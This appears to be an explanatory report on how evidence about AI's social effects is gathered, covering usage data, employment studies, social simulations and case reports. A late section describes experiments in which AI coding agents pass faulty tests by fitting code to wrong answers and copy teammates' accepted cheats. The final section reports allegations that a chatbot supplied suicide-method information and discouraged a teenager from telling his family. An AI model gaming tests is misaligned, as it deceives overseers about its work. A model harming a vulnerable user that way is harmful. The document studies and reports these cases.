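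Developers release some figures on how people use their products, such as Anthropic's estimate, cited earlier, that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The estimate is useful because nobody else could produce it, but the company chose the categories and the unit of counting, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. It also covers only one chatbot's users, who may differ from other voters.

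The unit matters a great deal for a claim about elections, because a share of conversations doesn't reveal how many people are involved. Suppose a person has 100 conversations with a chatbot during a campaign, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about the election. The chance that at least one is about the election is

1 − (1 − 0.0051)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 40%.

If a small group of enthusiasts has most of the political conversations, the same published figure could instead mean that a few per cent of users have them. A developer could show which case is true, without exposing any conversation, by reporting how many users had at least one political exchange over the whole campaign and how many had ten or more.

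Companies can also let an outside organisation examine confidential data and publish its judgment. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026, after examining the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

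But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means readers can't check the estimate and have to trust METR's judgment. A second reviewer with the same access could make a separate estimate to compare with METR's, without Anthropic publishing any more of the evidence.

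## Employment records, surveys and measures of job exposure

A company's logs can show that people use AI at work, but not whether an employer hired fewer people as a result. Evidence about jobs comes mostly from observational studies, which combine three kinds of information. Exposure scores are judgments about which tasks AI could do. Usage data describe which tasks people do with AI. Outcome data, from payrolls, tax records and government surveys, describe employment and pay.

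A job can be highly exposed to AI without workers using it much, and heavy use need not lead to job losses. AI may be able to draft a contract, but a law firm may forbid its use. If the firm allows it, the partners may give junior lawyers other work or take on more clients instead of hiring fewer people. Trials have found that AI makes people faster at many tasks, but an employer whose staff work faster may want fewer workers or more.

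### Exposure scores

Several of the main studies use exposure scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. GPT-4 labelled the tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

An occupation's exposure score is an average over its tasks, so it depends on how those tasks are weighted. Suppose a clerk enters invoices (scored 1), answers suppliers' queries through the company's own system (0.5) and greets visitors (0). If the tasks count equally, the clerk's exposure is 0.5. If they are weighted by the clerk's time, with 60% spent on invoices, 30% on queries and 10% on visitors, it is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75.

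In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) object that such labels reflect a model's prior, meaning what it absorbed in training, and that nobody can inspect the evidence behind them. When they asked models for labels in this way and changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are, more than 20% of the labels changed.

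Mouchel and colleagues built an alternative measure of exposure for 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. For each pair, a program searched more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and 19,000 research abstracts for evidence of what AI can do. A model then chose an exposure label using that evidence and survey answers about the job, such as how much of it happens face to face. The researchers also weighted tasks by how workers say they divide their time.

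Fewer than 1.6% of the new labels changed when the models' temperature setting changed. The method rated more tasks as unexposed than Eloundou and colleagues had, even though its instructions assumed a more capable AI agent from 2026. Its scores correlated 3.5% to 9.2% more strongly with actual use of Claude than the scores the same models gave without evidence. On 200 tasks where the two methods disagreed, the majority of five reviewers preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases.

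These results support the case for evidence that others can check, but they don't establish that the new scores are right, because a method can give the same wrong label every time. The reviewers didn't know which method had produced which label, but they were the authors themselves and members of their research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately. The usage measure is also an imperfect standard. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had already rated as feasible for AI. Mouchel and colleagues also accept that if employers are slow to adopt AI, a correct score for what it could do should be well above current use. Most practically, they call for researchers to date the scores and renew them, since studies published in 2026 still rely on GPT-4's labels.

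### What usage data add

Usage data come from AI companies' logs or from surveys. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by task and by whether people hand the task over ("automative" use) or work on it with the model ("augmentative" use). Surveys, unlike logs, can cover every company's products, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to report.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark. About 43% said their employer encouraged the use of chatbots. Where employers offered no encouragement, training or chatbot of their own, 41% of workers had still used a chatbot for work at least once. An exposure score would not distinguish workplaces that encourage chatbot use from those that don't.

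### A payroll comparison, step by step

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The records therefore show no sign of mass job losses overall, though workers aged 22 to 25 are an exception.

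The study's main comparison is a simple difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group the suspected cause affects with the change in a group it affects less. Set the number of young workers in each group at 100 in November 2022:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 | +10 |

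A before-and-after comparison would give a fall of 11, but that figure would include the effects of everything else that happened to young workers in those years. Subtracting the change among less exposed young workers, a rise of 10, gives −11 − 10 = −21. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have 110 workers instead of 89. The shortfall is 21 ÷ 110, or 19%, which is the study's headline figure.

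The method measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers look for indirect support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among older workers in the same occupations. They found that the gap among young workers came from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and that it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. With five other exposure scores, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth still fell by 10% to 13%.

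An earlier version by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) led with a 16% decline after adjusting for changes at each firm, whereas the current headline figure of 19% has no such adjustment. On the unadjusted measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The 2025 abstract described the results as "consistent with generative AI disproportionately impacting entry-level workers", while the 2026 abstract describes them as descriptive indicators and not causal estimates. The adjusted estimates had turned out to be sensitive to improvements in how the team processed the data.

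### Hiring cycles, interest rates and start dates

A slowdown in hiring can produce the same pattern even if AI has no effect. Suppose higher interest rates lead firms in an exposed occupation to halve their hiring for a year. The occupation has 40 workers aged 22 to 25, ten of each age, and hires only 22-year-olds. A year later, the ten 25-year-olds have turned 26 and only five new 22-year-olds have arrived, so 35 remain, a fall of 12.5%. The group aged 26 to 29, which also began with 40, loses the ten who turned 30 but gains the ten who turned 26, so its size doesn't change. If a less exposed occupation hired as usual, difference-in-differences would show a 12.5% fall in employment among young workers in the exposed occupation and no change among older ones.

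The example adapts one from *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, in which a complete one-year freeze shrinks the youngest group by 25%. They found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates at that time, and the increases totaled more than 5 percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that firms could have reorganized around AI so quickly, since OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT for businesses until August 2023.

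Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using existing estimates of how much employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates than others, such as construction. Adjusting for this barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 17.9 to 17.8 points in the August data. But the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

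Brynjolfsson and colleagues also conceded part of the objection in their reply. After adjusting for changes at each firm, they found that the decline became significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. Since then the gap has kept widening while interest rates have stabilized and fallen, so interest rates alone do not easily explain it.

Government data also give a mixed picture. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Interest-rate shocks may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Sweden's central bank raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. An analysis in ProMarket of Swedish job advertisements used that gap to separate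 the two causes and found little evidence of an effect from ChatGPT.

The choice of start date can change the result as much as the choice of comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked young workers' employment from 2018 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. This relative employment rose by about 13 points at the start of the pandemic, returned to its old level by November 2022, and then kept falling.

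| Start | End | Change in relative position |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | June 2026 | −17 points |
| Mid-2020 | June 2026 | −30 points |
| Mid-2020 | November 2022 | −13 points |

The large change in the last row can't be an effect of ChatGPT, because the row ends when ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also documents a decline that began before the release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that if the decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic, it should have stopped at the old level. That is a fair reply to the idea that the whole decline is a correction, but it doesn't explain what pushed the gap below that level.

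Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, if graduates' jobs are the ones AI can do, or a distortion, if young graduates had other troubles such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. These possibilities are hard to separate because more exposed occupations tend to have more graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35%. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which suggests that education doesn't explain the whole gap. Exposure made much less difference in occupations where more than 70% have degrees.

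Meng and Chen checked whether earlier downturns produced the same pattern. They measured changes on a logarithmic scale, where −0.1 is a fall of roughly 10%. In recent US administrative records, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 0.143 in exposed industries and rose by 0.082 in others, a difference of −0.225. The same difference among workers aged 35 to 44 was −0.047. Subtracting this from the younger group's difference gives a "triple difference" of −0.178. The triple difference was −0.168 after the 2001 recession and −0.193 after the 2008–2009 recession, both before generative AI existed.

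A gap of this size is therefore not in itself a sign of AI's effects. But in both earlier recessions, exposed industries lost older workers too, whereas this time the number of older workers held up. The recent gap is also larger than usual for periods without a downturn.

### Comparing employers that adopted AI with those that didn't

The US studies compare jobs by what AI could do in them. Humlum and Vestergaard instead compared people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with similar ones that hadn't. They linked their surveys to Danish records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

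Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and who used chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users elsewhere, but they already earned that much more before ChatGPT was released. After the release, users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. Users did switch occupations more often, frequently into better-paid ones.

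Denmark also lost early-career jobs in several exposed occupations, as the United States did. But the share of early-career staff fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, and the estimates exclude a difference of more than 0.33 percentage points. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so even at that limit adoption would have lowered the national share by

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points,

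against an actual fall of about 0.6 points. Adoption could explain at most about a quarter of the decline.

That calculation assumes that employers without chatbots were unaffected. If they also stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, hiring would have fallen in both groups and the comparison would show no effect. Economists call this the "missing intercept". Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI hadn't affected their earnings. But they surveyed only people with jobs in these occupations, which excluded graduates whom nobody hired.

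### Why the estimates differ

The estimates below are of different quantities. The intervals for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll figures and for Meng and Chen's come from the published standard errors.

| Source and records | Comparison | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, ADP payrolls to June 2026 | Ages 22–25, most against least exposed fifth of occupations | −18 points (−25 to −11) |
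| The same, adjusted for education | The same | −9 points (−19 to 1) |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | The same | −2.2 points (−5.5 to 1.1) |
| Meng and Chen, administrative records from 21 states to the end of 2025 | Ages 22–24 against 35–44, exposed against other industries | −16% (−24 to −8) |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Danish records to December 2024 | Early-career share of staff, workplaces that encourage chatbots against others | About 0 (excludes changes above 0.33 points) |

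Results from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, show how much the choice of records matters. Over the same two years, the gap in ADP's payroll data was about 13 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing better than others. Changes to the survey's weights in 2024 may explain part of the disagreement. The payroll result therefore has some support in white-collar industries, but its 19% figure should not be applied to the whole economy.

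Results also depend on how researchers add up the data. Using another government survey, Meng and Chen found a triple difference of −0.127 when they compared national totals. The estimate shrank to −0.020 and was no longer significant when they gave equal weight to each group of workers defined by occupation, state and month. The first estimate describes what happened to the typical worker, while the second gives a tiny occupation in Wyoming as much weight as software development in California.

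The Danish and American results can both be right. The Danish data end in 2024, before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, once they adjusted for firms, the US decline was significant only from 2024. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot may also be too mild a change to affect hiring.

### A forecast, a causal estimate or a reason to legislate

People who build AI often base forecasts on what it can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Exposure scores can't show which forecast is more accurate, because they don't measure how fast firms will adopt AI or what they will do with the time it saves.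 The payroll gap can't either, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to predict whether it will continue.

Labour economists mostly want a causal estimate, so they argue over education controls and start dates. They treat the 19% gap as a fact that needs an explanation.

Policymakers use both kinds of number. Mouchel and colleagues note that the World Economic Forum, the International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization and the OECD have all published analyses that inform decisions about retraining and worker protection. News reports can describe findings in more causal terms than the original research did. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* examined the "relative association" of several factors with young people's prospects. In covering the paper, Higher Ed Dive reported that about a third of the rise in unemployment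 at ages 18 to 24 "was attributable to" growing demand for AI skills. A reader could easily conclude that unemployment would have risen by a third less without AI, which an association can't establish.

The cause of weak hiring matters more for some laws than for others. Help for young people looking for work makes sense whether AI or high interest rates reduced hiring, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) emphasizes the low rate of hiring in general. A tax on automation, or a limit on replacing junior staff with AI, would do little for young job seekers if firms stopped hiring because credit was expensive.

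### The result that would separate the explanations

The explanations imply different hiring patterns at individual employers. If AI is replacing junior workers, hiring of juniors should fall more at firms that adopt it than at similar firms that don't. The difference should appear after adoption and be largest where AI takes over whole tasks. If interest rates are responsible, firms with similar borrowing costs should cut junior hiring by similar amounts whether or not they use AI, and increase it again when credit gets cheaper.

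As Meng and Chen conclude, testing this requires records of each employer's hiring, replacement and departures, linked to its use of AI before it made those decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this with their current data because ADP removes the firms' identities. They found that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most, but those states may also have more technology firms that overhired during the pandemic. Firm-level evidence from the United States also conflicts. Meng and Chen cite one study in which junior hiring slowed at firms that adopted AI, and another in which firms that adopted Microsoft's Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

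The most informative next step would be to extend the Danish comparison through 2026, include AI agents, and record when each workplace adopted AI. If early-career jobs kept disappearing nationally, but no faster at the workplaces that use AI most, direct replacement would be an unlikely cause, though employers might still be hiring less in anticipation of AI. Researchers could test for that by asking firms for their reasons at the time they leave a junior post unfilled. If hiring at workplaces that use AI more and less had moved together before adoption, but a gap opened afterward and persisted as interest rates fell, that would be the strongest evidence so far that AI is reducing entry-level hiring.

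## Simulations of people and societies

Better payroll records could settle much of the argument about entry-level hiring, but some questions concern conditions that don't exist yet. Researchers can't yet observe an election in which every voter has a persuasive chatbot, and trials of scattered individuals miss effects that pass from person to person. They can instead simulate a population, change something for everyone in it, and compare the result with a run without the change.

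Researchers have two main ways to decide what the artificial people, called agents, do. In a rule-based agent model, they write the agents' behaviour as explicit instructions. In a language-model simulation, they describe each person to a language model and ask what that person would do, so the behaviour comes from a model trained on human text.

### A rule-based model, step by step

The economist Thomas Schelling published a well-known model of segregation in the early 1970s. In a common version, the inputs are a grid of houses with some left empty, two groups of households scattered at random, and a rule that each household wants at least 30% of its neighbours to belong to its own group.

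Under the interaction rule, a household moves to an empty house if its share of neighbours from its own group is below the threshold, and each move changes the neighbourhood for everyone nearby. Suppose three of a household's eight neighbours are from its own group (37.5%), which is enough for it to stay. If one of the three leaves and a household from the other group moves in, the share falls to 25%. The household then moves too, which may push one of its old neighbours below the threshold.

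The simulation's output is the average share of a household's neighbours who belong to its own group once households stop moving. With two groups of equal size, this share starts at about 50% and typically ends at around 70%. The societal claim is that a city can become heavily segregated even if every household would accept being in a local minority.

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they produced it in any real city. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) makes this point about agent models in general, since several different mechanisms can lead to the same pattern. It adds that Schelling's model leaves out structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods.

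Anyone can read the rules of such a model and rerun it with a threshold of 20% or 50%. But modellers often chose rules simply because they seemed sensible. Researchers who tried to replicate published models almost never succeeded, and some findings turned out to come from software bugs.

### A language-model simulation, step by step

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) describes a small artificial social network. Each agent has a persona, and a language model determines what the agent does. Agents can post, repost and follow one another, so they react partly to one another's output.

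The simulation produced a network of who follows whom, which had three problems that people often attribute to real platforms: agents clustered with like-minded agents, a small elite got most of the attention, and politically extreme users had disproportionate influence. The researchers then tried six changes to the platform, ranging from hiding engagement counts to using algorithms that promote posts with appeal across political divides.

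A change that weakens echo chambers among simulated agents might also weaken them among people on real platforms. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulation to compare several changes before testing any on people, because field experiments are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict access.

The claim holds only if the agents react to a change as users would, and their behavior follows no written rule that could be inspected. The echo chambers might have emerged from the agents' interactions, or the language model might have reproduced a pattern from research papers about echo chambers in its training data, a problem researchers call data leakage.

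### How researchers check their agents

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg's expanded review, covers 35 studies found in a March 2025 literature search. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, and 22 used such checks as their main method. Typically, people judged whether the agents seemed believable. In *Generative Agents* (2023), which launched this line of research with a virtual town called Smallville, 100 participants compared the agents' answers to interview questions. Some later studies had a language model do the judging. One person classified all 35 studies, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall reliance on subjective checks.

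Larooij and Törnberg judge simulations by operational validity, which means being accurate enough for the intended purpose. For example, evidence that agents' posts read like real posts gives little support to a study of how an algorithm changes what people share. It therefore helps to distinguish between testing whether a simulation matches answers people have already given, whether it predicts the effect of something new, and whether it reproduces what groups do.

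### Matching known answers

The best-known comparison with real survey answers is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), revised in November 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The model then predicted each person's answers from different amounts of information about them.

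| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for the finding that simulated people were 85% as accurate as real people repeating their own answers. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, still cites that figure. But a ratio of this kind makes almost any method look good. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3 ÷ 79.5, or 75%. It is more informative to ask how much of the gap between that crude guess and people's own consistency a simulation closes:

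(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%.

By the same calculation, the interview alone closes 50% of the gap and demographics close 5%. Researchers often simulate people from demographics alone, and these simulations barely distinguish one person from another.

A claim about a population depends more on the right spread of opinion than on getting each individual right. The simulated people's answers varied only 70% as much as real answers when the simulations used demographics alone, and 87% as much with the fullest information. Their attitudes also followed ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. The correlation was still 0.38 in the best-informed simulations. A study of polarization that used these simulated people would therefore start with a population more divided along party lines than the real one.

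Extra information didn't help the simulations predict behaviour in economic games, which participants played for real money. The simulations' errors were 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the error from predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28).

### Predicting new effects

A simulation can match people's answers closely and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. In an invented example, a message raises support for a policy by 5 points on a 100-point scale.

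| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Simulation A | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Simulation B | 51 | 52 | 1 |

Simulation B's answers are much closer to the real ones, but only simulation A gets the effect right. Someone checking both against an ordinary opinion poll would choose B.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used data from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of influencing views and behaviour on climate change. Three language models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to the human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points,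 twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between the error in predicting answers and the error in estimating effects was only 0.10.

Li and Ji also chose the prompt that best matched data from participants who had received no intervention, the only data a researcher would have before running an experiment. This prompt made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. One reason seems to be that the models tie behaviour too closely to attitudes. Belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at 0.11 among people and at least 0.39 among simulated people, so a message that changes simulated people's beliefs may also appear to change their behaviour.

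The three models were small and are now old, and the regressions had the advantage of learning from the human answers. The doubled error is therefore a poor guide to current systems. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, a much stronger model predicted the results of five published experiments. Its estimates correlated at 0.92 with the real effects, so it distinguished large effects from small ones well. But its typical estimate was 4.9 times too large even with the fullest information, and 8.2 times too large with demographics alone.

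The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who trusted a simulated effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed (4.9² ≈ 24). The simulations can also produce false positives. One of the five experiments had almost no effect on real people (0.04 standard deviations), but the simulation based on demographics showed a significant effect of 0.23. Five experiments are too few to establish how often the ranking will be right.

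### Reproducing group dynamics

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated groups with real ones that had discussed foreign-policy problems. In one experiment, participants chose between responses to an epidemic that were described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Some groups decided as equals, while others advised a leader who made the choice. Zhu and colleagues created a GPT-4o agent for each participant and gave it a persona based on survey data. In each round, all the agents in a group read the same chat and decided at the same time whether to add a message. When the discussion ended, each agent privately recorded a decision.

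Across three experiments and two kinds of group, the simulated effect pointed in the same direction as the real one in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The simulation gave no sign of predicting who responds most strongly. Its results matched the human results in 91 of 108 comparisons of how strongly different people responded, but in all 91 neither the simulation nor the human data showed a significant difference. The simulation missed all six differences that the researchers found among people.

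A simulation could still be useful as a supplement to a small human sample. Suppose it estimates an effect of 12 points for a whole population, and 10 points for the few people whom researchers have also tested in reality, where the true effect was 6. The corrected estimate is

12 + (6 − 10) = 8 points.

When Zhu and colleagues used a refined version of this correction with a quarter of the human data, adding simulated people barely reduced the average error, from 0.086 for the human data alone to 0.085. When the human sample overrepresented some kinds of people, the correction reduced the error in only 40.7% of trials.

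In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) looked at how behaviour develops over repeated interaction. In one game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People usually give about half at first and less as the game goes on. Eight of 11 models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none matched them at the end. The first round resembles a survey question, but the later decline depends on how players react to one another, which a simulated society has to get right.

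Bin Tareaf also tested whether models were repeating results from experiments in their training data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused got 40 points, which makes it sensible to refuse any lower offer. Only one of the 12 models set its threshold at 40. All 12 could run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may do better, but it is a good test for any model.

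### When the AI agents are the subject

Every result so far must be checked against how people behave, because the agents stand in for people. Other studies are about the agents themselves. Companies now run teams of AI agents that write software together, and how those teams behave matters whether or not people would behave the same way.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating in teams of AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with an automatic test that contained a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions banned code written to fit particular tests and told agents to report if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it passed anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer.

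When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To find out why, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the record's description of it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Agents seem to be influenced by seeing a method that works as well as by seeing approval.

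Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker than the ones in which Vaid controlled the record, because agents in the same network worked on the same problem. Some problems may make every agent more likely to cheat, so neighbours could cheat together without influencing each other. On one problem, only the planted agents cheated.

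The total of 20,111 agents counts some of them several times. The networks account for 9,167 of that total but contained only 2,292 agents, because Vaid counted each agent once in each of four rounds. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so the results don't apply to AI agents in general.

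Vaid's experiments are direct evidence about populations of AI agents, since they don't require assuming that agents resemble people, but they are only indirect evidence about society. Someone who claims that agent teams are making a country's software less reliable would need to know how often a first cheat appears in real companies, because Vaid planted it in most experiments. They would also need to know how common faulty tests are, how many cheats human reviewers catch, and how often human programmers under the same pressure do the same thing. Vaid's hypothesis came from research on people, who tend to copy those around them. The experiments show a similar pattern in agents, but they add nothing to the evidence about people.

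### The comparison with climate models

Climate scientists have no second Earth on which to test the effect of carbon dioxide, so they compare model runs with and without the extra gas. Defenders of social simulation argue that societies pose the same problem. In a simulation, researchers can change the rules for a whole population, test whether a proposed mechanism is enough to produce an observed pattern, and compare several policies under identical conditions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that climate scientists, conservation biologists and public-health researchers have developed workable interventions by combining models with experiments and observation.

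Their best example concerns Twitter's user-written notes, which usually appear after most of the sharing has happened. Researchers took the reduction in sharing that experiments had found, put it into a model in which posts spread like an infection, and fitted the model to data from the 2020 US election. It predicted that the notes would hardly change how much misinformation people saw, and later observations confirmed this. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a note halves further sharing, but 80% of the sharing happens before it appears and only a quarter of misleading posts ever get one. The total reduction is

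0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5%.

The comparison with climate models is limited because those models rest on physical laws that scientists established independently, and forecasts don't change how the atmosphere behaves. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, describe finding universal laws of social life as an old aspiration that each new computational method revives. Without such laws, trust in a simulated society has to come from its record on tests, and three kinds of test matter most.

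Researchers should calibrate the simulation on some data and check it on data they held back. This is harder with language models, because their training data may include the held-back results. The foreign-policy experiments that Zhu and colleagues simulated appeared in 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may have included their results. A cleaner check would use experiments that finished after the model's training or whose results are unpublished.

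A sensitivity analysis should show that the conclusion holds under changes that ought not to matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Reformatting a persona without changing its meaning shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. In Bin Tareaf's tests, reversing the order of the two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 points. Such checks are feasible. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports 595 runs that varied seven design choices, and *SocioVerse2* (2026) runs classic models once with hand-written rules and once with a language model to see whether the outcomes agree.

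Ye and colleagues would require more of these checks as the claim gets stronger. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs evidence that its result doesn't depend on one prompt or one model. One that explains why something happens needs checks on the agents' memory, interactions and environment, and one that recommends a policy needs the most checks. Using a similar scale, Bin Tareaf concludes that the simulated societies he tested can support only exploratory claims.

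The simulation should also make predictions that can fail, as the prediction about notes on Twitter could have. Vaid did this for experiments on agents by recording a range for each expected result before starting. Similarly, before a national age limit for social media takes effect, a team simulating it could publish the change it expects in teenagers' depression scores and say which results would count against the model.

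## Case reports, incident databases and court findings

A case report starts with someone who has already been harmed and works back to a possible cause. Doctors rely on such reports to notice side effects too rare for trials to catch. One well-documented case can establish that a harm is possible, but it provides very little evidence of how often the harm happens.

### What one wrongful arrest proves

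In October 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a blurred still from the security video through face-recognition software, and the results included an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. A security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft itself then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. In January 2020 Detroit officers arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

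The arrest, which Kou and colleagues also cite, proves that the software can lead police to an innocent person. The software returned a wrong match from a poor image, the line-up added no independent evidence, and nobody checked where Williams had been that day. The case also supports the stronger conclusion that the software was a cause of this arrest, because police had no other reason to suspect Williams and would almost certainly not have arrested him for this theft without the match. The officers' choices were causes too. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people on a face-recognition result alone.

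The case can't show how common such arrests are. Ten known wrongful arrests might come from ten thousand searches or from ten million, and some victims accept a plea deal or never learn that software picked them out. It also can't show that wrongful arrests have become more frequent. Witnesses looking through police photographs also pick out innocent people, so a claim about how much risk the software adds needs the error rates of both methods.

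### Suicide and delusion after long chatbot use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT heavily for months, and his parents have sued OpenAI. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, transcripts reportedly show the chatbot offering empathetic support. It also allegedly gave him information about methods, validated his attempts and at times discouraged him from telling his family.

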